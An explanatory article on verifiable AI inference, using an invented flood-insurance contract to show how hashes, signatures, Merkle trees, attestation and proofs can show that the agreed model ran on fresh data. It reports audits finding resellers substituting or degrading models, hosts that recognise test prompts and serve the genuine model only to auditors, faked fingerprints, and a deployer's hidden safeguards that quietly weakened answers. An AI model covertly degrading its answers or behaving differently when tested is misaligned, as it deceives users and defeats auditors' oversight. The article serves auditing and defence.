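# Proving on a public ledger that the right AI model ran on sound, current data

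## What has to be proved before anyone can trust a model's answer?

Verifiable inference is a group of techniques for checking an answer from an AI model that ran on somebody else's computer. Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. The largest models need expensive hardware, and many developers keep their weights secret, so most people use a model by sending a request to a company's server. The reply doesn't show which model produced it. The checking techniques rely on cryptography, special features of computer chips, and having someone else repeat the computation. Some systems also post their evidence to a public ledger, a record that anyone can read and nobody can change unnoticed.

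Four parties matter. The developer trains the model. The host, which may be the developer, a cloud company or a reseller, controls the machine that runs the model, including its operating system and hardware. The user sends the input and acts on the answer. An outside auditor tests the model or checks afterwards what was running.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes two ways a user can receive text that the named model did not produce. Either a routing service secretly substitutes another model to save money, or an attacker tampers with the output on its way to the user. Users can't check the output by running the model at home, because large models are too big for that, as Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources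 FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, describes a related problem for auditors, who cannot confirm that the model they are testing is the one the public gets. If the public gets a modified version, the test results don't apply to it.

### An invented case: flood insurance

Suppose the owner of a riverside warehouse buys flood cover in the form of a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that acts automatically on the inputs it receives. Every morning, four river gauges owned by a public water agency report the water level. A flood model trained by a small research firm uses the four readings to estimate the probability that the river will flood the district within two days. If the estimate is above 0.8, the contract immediately pays the owner 50,000 euros, without a visit from a claims adjuster.

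Every computer that maintains a blockchain repeats every calculation on it, so running a large model there would cost far too much. Instead, a cloud company hosts the model and posts the result. Suppose an honest run gives 0.83 on a wet morning. The insurer would save 50,000 euros if the host posted 0.79 instead, and on a dry morning the owner would gain as much from a false 0.81. Either of them has a reason to bribe the host, and a thief who breaks into the host's servers could change the result without the host's cooperation.

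Contracts roughly like this have existed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that joins blockchains to AI, mentions AXA's flight-delay insurance product, Fizzy, as a use that depends on outside data. The flood contract adds a model between the data and the payout. In the general arrangement the survey describes, the parties record in the contract in advance which model and data source they will use, and they deposit money as security. When the data arrive, one of them delivers the result, and the contract checks it, which is the hard part, before moving any funds.

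### What a compromised host can do

A compromised host is one that is dishonest or that an attacker has taken over. The two cases are the same to the person checking, because either way the machine is under hostile control. The company's good reputation is no evidence about a server that an intruder runs.

Such a host can read and change anything in the machine's memory that special hardware does not protect. It can delay, drop or resend messages, and sign statements with any secret key it holds. It can also restart the machine from a saved copy, erasing what happened since. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for proving the answers of commercial language models, assumes an opponent this strong. In its model, the provider has all the weights, keys and user data, picks which requests to answer, and may abandon an attempted proof and try again as often as it likes.

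The host cannot forge the signature of a water agency whose secret key it has never had, and it cannot secretly rewrite a ledger that many outsiders have copied. Most of the techniques work by putting something important outside the host's control in one of these ways. How well they work depends on who the host is. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the point of use against different kinds of adversary, including a deployer that lies about which model it is serving, and found none adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

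### Five claims inside one

Allen and colleagues reduce the user's worry to whether Output = Program(Input), which the user cannot check. The statement "the right model ran on good data" also covers where the input came from and when. It contains five separate claims.

1. *The model is the agreed one.* A compromised host can load a smaller or older model, or a copy whose weights it has compressed to save memory. It can also load weights that somebody has retrained to give normal forecasts everywhere except in the warehouse's district.

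2. *The host executed the model as specified.* Here the weights are right and the run is wrong. Song lists ways of saving money on a language model that fit this description, among them skipping layers, cutting off part of the input and reducing the amount of reasoning. If the flood model uses random numbers, as many simulations do, the host can run it fifty times and post the lowest result, unless the contract has fixed the random seed beforehand.

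3. *The inputs came from the named source, unaltered.* The host can change gauge 3 from 2.90 metres to 1.90, or feed in readings from a calmer river.

4. *The inputs were recent.* The host can use the agency's genuine readings from last Tuesday. Every figure is authentic, and the forecast is useless.

5. *The answer delivered is the one computed.* The host can do everything properly, get 0.83 and post 0.79. It can also post a real answer from an earlier day.

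Other authors divide the problem differently. Allen and colleagues use two headings, computational integrity (the program really ran) and data integrity (the program really fetched its data from the stated place). Grace Kind's blog post on verifiable inference uses four, requiring that the input, the parameters, the model and the output each be what the user and the provider agreed or exchanged. None of Kind's four concerns the age of the data. That hardly matters for a chatbot, because the user has only just typed the question, but it matters a great deal for an insurance contract, so the list above includes freshness as a separate item.

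Proving one claim does not prove the others. Even with a perfect proof that the agreed model turned last Tuesday's readings into 0.31, the owner would go unpaid on the day of the flood because the readings were out of date. Proving all five claims still would not oblige the host to answer, and a bribed host could stay silent on wet mornings. This is one reason the arrangement that Allen and colleagues describe includes deposits, so that a party that fails to deliver loses money.

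### Hashes, signatures, commitments and nonces

A *hash* is a fixed-length value, commonly 256 bits, that a public formula computes from a file of any length. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash or build a file to match a given one. The research firm can therefore publish the hash of its flood model's weights, and anyone who later receives the file can check that it is the same one. The hash does not show that the host used that file to produce a particular answer, and proving this is most of the difficulty of the subject.

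A *digital signature* ties a message to the holder of a secret key. The water agency signs "gauge 3, 2.90 m, 06:00, 14 March" with its secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the host changes a digit, the check fails. A signature shows who vouched for a message, so its worth depends on the signer. Some services offer signed receipts for their answers, but Song objects that such a receipt comes from the party whose cheating the user wants to detect. The receipt does help in a later dispute, because the host cannot deny having sent the answer.

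A *commitment* is a published value that fixes data so that nobody can swap it later, and it may also hide the data. A plain hash both fixes and hides a large file of secret weights tolerably well, but it doesn't hide small data. A river level between 0 and 10 metres, to the nearest centimetre, has only 1,001 possible values, so anyone can hash them all and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to mix in a long secret random number *r* and publish C = H(*r*, *x*), where H is the hash function and *x* is the data. To open the commitment, its maker reveals *r* and *x*, and anyone can recompute C to check it.

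A *nonce* is a random number that the checker sends with a request and that must reappear in the reply, under a signature or inside a proof. A host cannot reuse a reply it recorded yesterday, because that reply contains a different number. But a nonce shows only that the reply is new. The host can still take today's nonce and run the model on last week's readings. The fourth claim therefore requires signed times on the readings themselves and a rule in the contract for how old they can be.

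### A Merkle tree with one reading altered

The agency could publish four hashes for four gauges, but publishing a hash for each of a million pieces of data would be clumsy. A *Merkle tree* reduces the hashes to one value, the root, by repeatedly hashing them in pairs. The hashes in the drawing below are invented and cut to four characters. The arrows show what changes when the host lowers the reading of gauge 3.

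```
                        root
                    7c1e -> e05b
                   /            \
                4fa2          91d3 -> 2a6c
               /    \          /         \
           b81f     03ce   d47a -> 66f0   5e29
            |        |          |          |
         gauge 1  gauge 2    gauge 3    gauge 4
         2.10 m   2.40 m     2.90 m     3.10 m
                            -> 1.90 m
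```

The false reading changes its own hash, then the hash of the right-hand pair, then the root. If the agency has already published 7c1e, the host's version does not match and the contract can reject it.

The tree also lets someone check one reading without seeing the others. To confirm gauge 3, a checker who has only the root needs the reading, the neighbouring hash 5e29 and the left-hand hash 4fa2. The checker hashes the reading to get d47a, hashes d47a with 5e29 to get 91d3, and hashes 4fa2 with 91d3 to get the root. With four pieces of data, checking one takes two extra hashes. Each doubling of the data adds one more, so checking one piece among a million takes about twenty.

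The saving matters for AI because a single run of a large model produces a huge number of intermediate values. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a system in which the host puts these values in Merkle trees and posts the roots on a blockchain. Checkers then recompute the work at positions the host could not predict. Song commits to the record of a run in a similar tree and adds a random number to each entry, for the same reason the river level needed one.

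Two kinds of public ledger can hold such values. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together under common rules, so no single operator decides what it contains. A transparency log is an append-only list that one operator keeps and outsiders check. In the flood case, the commitment to the model would go on the ledger when the owner buys the policy, and the root of the readings would be added each morning.

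### Hardware, mathematics or doing it again

Hashes and signatures identify what went into a calculation and what came out. Showing that the calculation took place requires other evidence, of which there are three main sources. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) covers all three and their weaknesses. It reports on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that the research organisation FAR.AI held with the Center for AI Safety.

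Hardware evidence comes from a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that is meant to keep its contents safe from the host. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the code it loaded. The checker has to trust the chip's maker and assume that it handles its keys properly and that the design has no flaws. Allen and colleagues note that these environments are built to resist hostile software, so the checker must also trust the cloud company to guard the hardware against physical attack. This is a problem when the cloud company is the party under suspicion.

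Mathematical evidence is a proof of inference, a piece of data showing that a committed model gives a particular output for a particular input. The checker need not trust the host or any chip maker, but must assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for anyone to solve and that the checking program is correct. The program's correctness can't be taken for granted. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with university and industry collaborators, exists as a paper, a formally verified protocol and running code, but Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the three agree. Making such proofs has historically taken many orders of magnitude more computation than the inference itself.

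Re-execution means that somebody else runs the model again and compares the results. The checker has to trust that at least one of the people re-running it is honest, and that person needs the weights, the complete input and any random seed. Song observes that a customer of a model with secret weights has only part of the input. Correct runs can also differ slightly, because chips round their sums and the order of addition affects the rounding. A difference in the third decimal place is harmless for most forecasts, but at 0.800 it makes a difference of 50,000 euros.

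All three sources are relevant mainly to the first two claims and, with some care, to the fifth. The contract still depends on the agency's signatures and timestamps to establish the origin and age of the readings, because it is easy to make a valid proof about forged readings.

Even if all five claims hold, the forecast may be wrong. Driftwood may have jammed gauge 3, leading the agency to unknowingly sign a wrong number. Allen and colleagues are clear that an oracle, a service that brings outside facts to a smart contract, can show that a weather report came from a particular website but not that it rained. The model may also be poor, perhaps because the research firm trained it before the town upstream built a new embankment. Knowing exactly which weights ran does little to show whether they behave well, and according to the survey, there is no generally effective way to find a backdoor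 planted during training, even with access to the weights. Posting the forecast to a ledger would preserve any mistake permanently. To learn whether 0.83 was a good forecast, the owner needs an auditor with flood records. The five claims then establish that the auditor's verdict is about the model that actually ran.

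## Are users ever served the wrong model, and can they tell from its answers?

Model substitution means serving a different, smaller or altered model under the name of the promised one. Some of the best evidence of it concerns unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied what they call shadow APIs. An API is the interface through which a program sends requests to a model. Shadow API operators use their own credentials to sell access to models such as GPT-5, including in countries where the developer doesn't offer them. The operators don't document where the requests go.

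The researchers, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, started with the published code of papers from two 2024 conferences. They searched the code for the addresses of unofficial services, searched GitHub for other projects using the same addresses, and repeated this until they found no new services. They found 17 services and 187 research papers that had used them. Individuals who disclosed no clear identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

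Between September and December 2025, the group tested three of the services in depth, with eight models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model sold by one service). To guess which model was answering, they used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends specially written questions and finds the closest match in a database of known models' answers. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the model on sale. Three more matched the right model, but loosely.

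Zhang and colleagues also tried the tool on six endpoints they had built, where they knew which model was answering. It was right 96% of the time, so its errors can hardly account for eleven failures. But four of the eleven don't look like attempts to save money, because the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini.

### Different behaviour, same model

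The largest fall in quality came from endpoints that passed the fingerprint check. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's official service and about 37% through each of the three shadow services, even though all three matched the model's fingerprint. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the services ran the real model with its intermediate reasoning switched off or sharply reduced. If so, the services satisfied the first of the five claims, that the agreed model ran, but not the second, that it ran as specified.

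Every combination of identity and performance turned up in the audit:

| Model on sale | Service | Closest fingerprint | Accuracy against the official service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | E | GPT-5-mini | Close on medical and legal questions |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | A, E and H | Gemini-2.5-flash | About 47 points lower on MedQA |
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | 2 to 8 points lower on a mathematics test |
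| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A | DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason at length | 39 points lower on the same test |

The group therefore treats two kinds of finding separately. Lower accuracy or irregular delays show that an endpoint does not reproduce the official one, but they do not establish the cause. The group claims evidence of substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model. Even then, it regards the match as support rather than proof and draws no conclusion about the seller's intent.

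Later measurements found similar problems at gateways, businesses that offer many companies' models through one account. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on answers from official services and applied them to ten commercial gateways. The classifiers recognised 97% of the official service's GPT-5 answers as GPT-5. The share was the same at one gateway but only 13% at another. Lin, Wan and colleagues conclude that some gateways may be sending requests to a different model, though the evidence does not prove it.

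### Comparing two piles of answers

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an auditor can't simply ask both services the same question and see whether the answers are identical. The thing to compare is how often each service gives each possible answer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. The auditor collects a pile of answers from each service, picks a way of scoring how similar two answers are, and computes:

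MMD = average similarity within the official pile + average similarity within the suspect pile − 2 × average similarity between the piles

If the same model wrote both sets of answers, an answer resembles those in the other set as much as those in its own, so the result is close to zero.

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and a pair of answers scores 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The official model answers "yes" 80% of the time and the suspect model 50%. Two official answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two suspect answers match with probability 0.50, as does a pair with one answer from each model. The MMD adds the first two probabilities and subtracts twice the third, giving 0.68 + 0.50 − 1.00 = 0.18. An endpoint serving the official model would give 0.68 + 0.68 − 1.36 = 0. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two texts agree.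 To check whether a result above zero is due to chance, the auditor can pool the two sets of answers, split them at random many times, and count how often a split gives a value at least as large.

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, this test had a median power of 77.4% against altered models, including quantized ones. Quantization means storing weights or doing arithmetic with fewer bits, which saves money and slightly changes the outputs. In summer 2024, audits costing less than a dollar each applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies selling access to Meta's Llama models, and flagged 11. Perplexity's version of one model was about as far from Meta's published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its answers varied less than they should have, which could be due to a change in settings rather than a different model.

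### Names, classifiers, probabilities and ranks

Lin and colleagues rejected the easiest test, asking the model its name, because a hidden instruction can make any model give any name. Even a truthful reply would not show whether the host had quantized the weights.

A text classifier can be trained on labelled examples to identify which model wrote a passage. Classifiers can tell different models apart well, but they have scored close to 50% at telling a model from its quantized copy, about the same as guessing.

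Log probabilities contain much more information than the text of an answer. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and some services return the logarithms of the highest ones. An auditor can compare these with the official model's figures without estimating them from many sampled answers. But many services return only text, and differences in chips and software change the figures slightly. A dishonest host can also make up the figures it returns.

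The rank-based uniformity test avoids this last problem by computing the probabilities on the auditor's own copy of the model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send an ordinary prompt to the endpoint once and have the authentic copy answer it 100 times. They score each answer by how far down the authentic model's list of likely tokens its tokens fall, then rank the endpoint's score against the other 100. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so over 100 prompts the ranks should spread out evenly, while a substitute's ranks tend to cluster.

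Each test's statistical power was averaged over every share of substituted requests, from none to all. Against 4-bit versions of three small models, the rank test averaged between 0.39 and 0.64, and MMD between 0.21 and 0.63. Neither test worked against 8-bit versions of two of the models, where average power stayed below 0.1.

Zhu and colleagues also found a false alarm. Hugging Face's hosted version of one model left out the space at the start of each answer. This shifted every character by one place, and the MMD test flagged the endpoint every time. After they restored the space, the test flagged it in only 21% of trials.

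### When only one request in ten goes to the substitute

A host can save money with less risk of detection by substituting another model only some of the time. Suppose the host in the yes-or-no example sends one request in ten to the other model. The endpoint then returns "yes" 77% of the time instead of 80%, and the MMD is 0.0018, compared with 0.18 when every request goes to the other model. The MMD falls by a factor of 100 because it is a squared distance.

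Differences between honest providers make such a small signal even harder to find. Providers choose their own temperature (how random the choice of words is), penalise repetition and add default instructions, usually without telling anyone. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) raised the thresholds of the MMD and rank tests until they stopped flagging honest providers. With 200 requests, neither test could then detect 10% substitution.

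Their own test uses the fact that a change of settings affects all the answers, while partial substitution adds a few odd ones. It scores how surprising each answer is under the claimed model, adjusts the assumed temperature until the batch as a whole looks normal, and counts the answers that still stand out. Against 10% substitution, it had a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 test settings, for less than 16 cents in API charges. The auditor needs the model's weights. In long answers, the test never caught one substitute more than 7% of the time, even when that substitute supplied a quarter of the answers. It was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform.

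The test's results also depend on which settings the auditor counts as legitimate. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties off their list, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits on short answers. Their list included some 4-bit weights, so a host that quantizes may pass because the auditor allows it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a related problem with *IRIS*, an auditing method for gateways. *IRIS* flagged a different underlying model in 78% of audits, but it also flagged the right model in 61% when only the reasoning effort had changed.

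### A host that recognises the test

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test for complete substitution by asking a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models choose some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. Five such questions, asked fifty times each, cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents on the four models whose costs they examined, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For all four, the verdict was right more than 99.5% of the time. The auditor first needs 5,000 answers from a trusted endpoint, but can reuse them in later audits.

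Few ordinary customers ask for a random number fifty times, though. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest host can watch for these questions, send them to the genuine model and give everyone else the cheap one. The audit then tests only the model that auditors receive. The same trick works against standard benchmarks, whose questions are public, and Zhu and colleagues warn that it could work against the MMD test, which sends each prompt several times.

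The rank test is harder for a host to spot because it sends each ordinary prompt only once. The paper that introduced it does not test it against a host that knows the method, but suggests that such a host might cheat by keeping the genuine model for prompts on which the substitute would produce unusual ranks. A host could also choose which model to run without studying the prompts, based on the customer's price tier or how busy its machines are. An auditor who tests with an expensive account when demand is low would then learn little about what other customers receive.

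*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) notes that people can also fake fingerprints. Zhang and colleagues concede that a good enough imitation of the claimed model could pass both LLMmap and the MMD test.

### Cheap suspicion

The great advantage of these tests is that they don't require the host's permission. For a few cents, a researcher can find out that a reseller's "GPT-5" looks wrong before building a study on it. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing an endpoint before use, repeating a few of the questions daily or every few thousand requests, and publishing the results with the study. This should catch careless hosts and those that replace the model completely, which seems to be enough to find many problems in the present market. Most methods need reference answers from the official service, and *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* points out that auditors must collect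 them again whenever the developer updates the model.

A failed test is still weak grounds for an accusation. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in twenty endpoints serving the right model fails by chance, and a missing space or an unexpected setting can make such an endpoint fail every time. A pass is even weaker evidence that the endpoint is serving the right model. On the endpoints that Zhang and colleagues built themselves, the MMD test accepted a substitute model in nearly 19% of trials, even though they had not tried to disguise the substitutes.

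In the flood case, the insurer and the warehouse owner could send the host a hundred old sets of river readings and compare its forecasts with the research firm's own. The comparison might well expose a cruder model that the host had secretly installed. But a bribed host would answer all hundred correctly and change one number on the wet morning. No statistical test on past answers would detect the change, because 0.79 is an ordinary output for the genuine model.

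More testing does not solve this, because the contract pays out on a single answer and the tests evaluate answers in batches. Evidence about that answer has to come from attestation, a proof of inference, or re-execution.

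## What exactly is "the correct model"?

Attestation, proofs of inference and re-execution all compare a run with a description of the model that someone published in advance. For the flood contract, the obvious description is a hash of the weights file. This would catch a host that swapped or retrained the weights, but other things also affect the probability the model computes from four river readings.

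Suppose the research firm's model comes with a short script that subtracts each gauge's zero point from its reading. A bribed host could edit the script to subtract another half metre without changing the weights. The hash of the weights would still match, but the forecast would fall from 0.83 to perhaps 0.40. A file hash can also be too strict. If the firm saves the same weights as two files instead of one, the hashes change even though the forecasts stay the same.

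A hosted language model has many more parts of this kind. One is the number format. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) converted the open model Qwen2.5-32B to whole-number arithmetic to prove its runs, and the converted model's most likely next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. Another is the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens and gives each one a number. If the tokenizer is wrong, the model receives the wrong numbers even when its weights are correct. Many services also put hidden standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text. A sampling rule chooses words using the model's probabilities, and a reasoning budget limits how much the model can write to itself before answering. Zhang and colleagues suspected that a cut in reasoning caused the 47-point fall on medical questions.

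A host can also add an adapter, a small set of separately trained weights that changes the model's behaviour. It can add a classifier too, which is another model that screens requests so that the service can block some or send them to a different model.

Classifiers can measurably change a model's performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes them as configurations of one model with the same weights. Fable is the public version, with extra safeguards, and Mythos is for vetted partners. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, Mythos scored 88.0% and Fable 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable's trials, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over after a safety refusal. A hash of the weights would be the same for both configurations, so it could not show which one ran.

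### Fourteen things to fix

FlashProve-Next has an unusually full specification of a hosted model. In Song's design, the provider commits to fourteen items:

| Item | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| W | The weights, as the exact bits the provider deploys |
| dtype | The number format, which determines what those bits mean |
| graph | The operations in the model and how they connect, so that the host can't skip a layer |
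| Tok | The tokenizer |
| Pre | Other preparation of the input, such as the processing of images |
| Render | The templates that arrange a conversation into one sequence |
| Inject | Hidden text that the provider adds, including the system prompt |
| Sample | The rule for choosing each token from the model's probabilities |
| K_prf | A secret key that helps generate the random numbers for those choices |
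| MaskCompile | The method for restricting the output to a format the user has requested |
| Stop | The conditions that end an answer |
| Cost | How much of the total work each operation counts for |
| Tol | How much rounding error each operation may have |
| Caps | A table of the service's capabilities |

Cost and Tol are included for the proof, which checks a sample of the work. If the provider could set the costs afterwards, it could assign a cost of nearly zero to the operations it had skipped. Reasoning effort has no separate entry, and Song treats it as part of the hidden configuration. An adapter would have to appear in both the weights and the graph.

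The provider publishes one value for all this, called model_id. Slightly simplified, the formula is:

model_id = H(*r*, C_W, C_raw, C_cfg)

Here *r* is a random number. C_raw commits to the deployed bits. C_W commits to the numbers those bits represent and to parts that change only when the weights do, such as the graph and the tokenizer. C_cfg covers the hidden prompts, templates, sampling key and sampling settings, which the provider changes more often. A one-time proof shows that the numbers in C_W are decoded correctly from the bits in C_raw. Without this proof, a provider could prove statements about good weights while serving worse ones.

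Even under this specification, the random numbers depend partly on a nonce that the provider picks for each request. Song does not claim to stop a provider from trying several nonces and keeping the answer it prefers. That freedom may be tolerable for a chatbot, but not for the flood contract.

### How developers sign a model

Developers of open models can publish a reference value in a standard format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes this format, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed with contributors from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer.

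The signature covers a manifest, which is a list of files and their hashes. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, the signing tool hashes every file that belongs to the model and records each file's path next to its hash. The flood model's manifest might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

```
weights.bin      9c41
prepare.py       27e0
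gauges.json      b6d8
```

If the host edits prepare.py to subtract the extra half metre, the second hash no longer matches. Open language models usually come with their tokenizer and default settings in separate files, so a manifest can cover those too.

Anyone can sign a folder of files, so the checker has to know whose signature to expect. OpenSSF's tool accepts an ordinary pair of keys, a self-signed certificate or Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to online accounts. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate that names the account and expires within minutes, so the developer has no long-lived secret key to lose. It also records the signing in a public transparency log.

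To verify the result, the user gives the tool the model's folder, the signature, the account that should have signed and the identity provider, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* sets out. The tool recomputes the hashes and checks the signature and the account. For IBM's own models, IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to expect the account granite.preview@ibm.com, and to make sure beforehand that nobody has added, removed or changed any files. The expected account matters because an attacker could replace both the model and the signature, and the new signature would be valid for the attacker's account.

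An attacker who broke into IBM's account could pass even this check. The documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1* therefore advises signers to watch the log for uses of their identity that they don't recognise. HiddenLayer reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, are adopting the standard.

Model signing protects people who download a model. OpenSSF's rationale is that the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it. A customer of a hosted model doesn't download it, so they can use the manifest only as a reference value when checking other evidence about the run.

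### Public weights, secret weights and commitments that wear out

For an open model, the reference value can be a plain Merkle root. Solberg's system, Sable, converts the published weights with a fixed program and builds a Merkle tree from the result. Anyone can download the weights, repeat both steps and get the same root. The root therefore identifies a model that outsiders can examine, and it can be reused for any number of proofs.

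A developer who keeps the model's weights secret needs a hiding commitment, which mixes in random numbers. Outsiders cannot recompute it, so they have only the developer's word that it corresponds to the advertised model. They can still verify that the model running in April is the one the developer committed to in March.

Some hiding commitments also wear out, because each proof gives away a little about the weights. The systems in question treat a row of weights as part of a polynomial, commit to a long list of the polynomial's values, and let the checker see a few of them in each proof. Take two secret weights, 3 and 5, and hide them with one random number, 7:

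p(*x*) = 3 + 5*x* + 7*x*²

The committed list begins p(1) = 15, p(2) = 41, p(3) = 81. A checker who sees only the 15 learns nothing about the weights, since any two weights could give 15 with a suitable random number. A checker who sees all three values can solve for both weights and the random number. Real rows are much longer and contain more random numbers, which delays the leak but doesn't prevent it. Song shows that adding a fresh mask to each proof does not help, because the checker still has to read values from the same fixed list.

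Solberg reports that FlashProve's hiding commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. Sable's proofs are not designed for secrecy, and he estimates that they would reveal a set of closed weights after about 20,000 uses. FlashProve-Next avoids FlashProve's batch limit by checking the listed values inside the proof, where the public never sees them.

A developer can replace a worn-out commitment by committing to the same weights again with new random numbers. The new commitment looks unrelated to the old one, so outsiders can't tell the renewal from a change of model unless the developer also proves that the weights are the same.

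### The right weights, made to answer badly

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic announced that Fable would be less effective on requests about developing frontier language models, such as help with training infrastructure. Unlike the safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, these limits "will not be visible to the user". The methods included changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push the model's internal values in a chosen direction) and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which typically means an adapter. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

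In Song's table, these methods would change the injected text, the graph and the weights respectively. None requires changing the main weights file, so its hash would have matched throughout. Tests on the answers would probably have missed the safeguards too, because an auditor sending 1,000 requests resembling ordinary traffic would have had about a 74% chance of triggering none of them.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports researchers' objection that a tool should either do what the user asks or make clear that it won't. A user who received a deliberately weakened answer had no way to know. A second post by Willison, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), quotes Anthropic's argument that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while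 a hidden one can be narrower and affect fewer harmless requests. That may be true, but a researcher could still mistake a weakened answer for the best the model could do. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and dropped it the day after the release.

The system card's changelog for 11 June records the replacement. Flagged requests in Anthropic's apps now go to an Opus model, and the user gets a notice. The standard interface for programs blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason, though developers can opt in to automatic fallback. The same request to "Fable 5" can therefore produce an Opus answer in an app and a refusal through the standard interface.

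Fable kept changing under the same name. Anthropic suspended it on 12 June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. In August, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The successor, Fable 5.1, has the same structure, with weights identical to those of Mythos 5.1 but different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models.

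*Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research organisation Forethought, uses this episode to argue that a company's published aims for training a model do not determine how the deployed model behaves. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of those aims, asks the model to do its best or be open about falling short, but the hidden safeguards produced the opposite behaviour. Forethought wants companies to publish "system specs" that apply to the whole service, and to pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that depend on the user or the topic. It concedes that pledges give rather weak protection and expects third-party verification to follow.

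A cryptographic commitment would bind Anthropic more strongly than a pledge, but only to what the commitment covers. If Anthropic had committed to a full configuration with no degrading step, it could not have produced a valid proof for a degraded answer, but if the configuration had included the step from the start, the degraded answers would have counted as correct. If the commitment was a hiding one, outsiders could not have found the step by reading it. Anthropic revealed the safeguards in one sentence of a 319-page document, and a commitment would not have forced it to write that sentence. Users would need either a readable description of the interventions, with proof that it is complete, or an auditor who is allowed to inspect the configuration.

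Song leaves external classifiers out of the first version of FlashProve-Next and suggests that providers commit to each one as a separate model. The provider would also have to set in advance the rule for what happens when a classifier flags a request, since the same classifier can lead to a refusal, an answer from Opus, or a worse answer without the user being told.

### New versions, withdrawn versions and test reports

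If a commitment covers the whole service, each of those changes to Fable requires a new commitment. FlashProve-Next makes small changes easier by keeping the weights' part of the commitment when only a prompt or key changes. The present version still has to repeat the setup proof, which took about an hour on a single graphics card for a model with 0.6 billion weights. The new model_id is also completely different from the old one, so a customer who sees only the two values can't tell an edited prompt from a new set of weights.

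For the flood contract, suppose the research firm retrains its model to account for the new embankment upstream. It can sign a notice that gives the old commitment, the new one and the date of the change. The parties then have to decide what effect the notice has. If the contract accepts any version the firm signs, the firm, or a thief with its key, can change the odds of a payout halfway through the policy. If both the insurer and the owner must agree, either can block a correction that would cost them money. A reasonable compromise is to keep the original version until the policy ends unless both consent to a change. Whatever they choose, the contract should check each forecast against the version in force that morning.

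Withdrawing a bad version is harder, because a signature stays mathematically valid forever. If the firm discovers that its March version misreads gauge 2, the host can keep running that version and showing the firm's genuine signature. The firm has to publish a signed revocation, and the contract has to check for one before it accepts a forecast. The contract can't rely on the host to deliver the revocation, since a host that benefits from the fault would withhold it. The contract also needs a rule for when it needs a forecast but no approved version exists, such as sending a claims adjuster.

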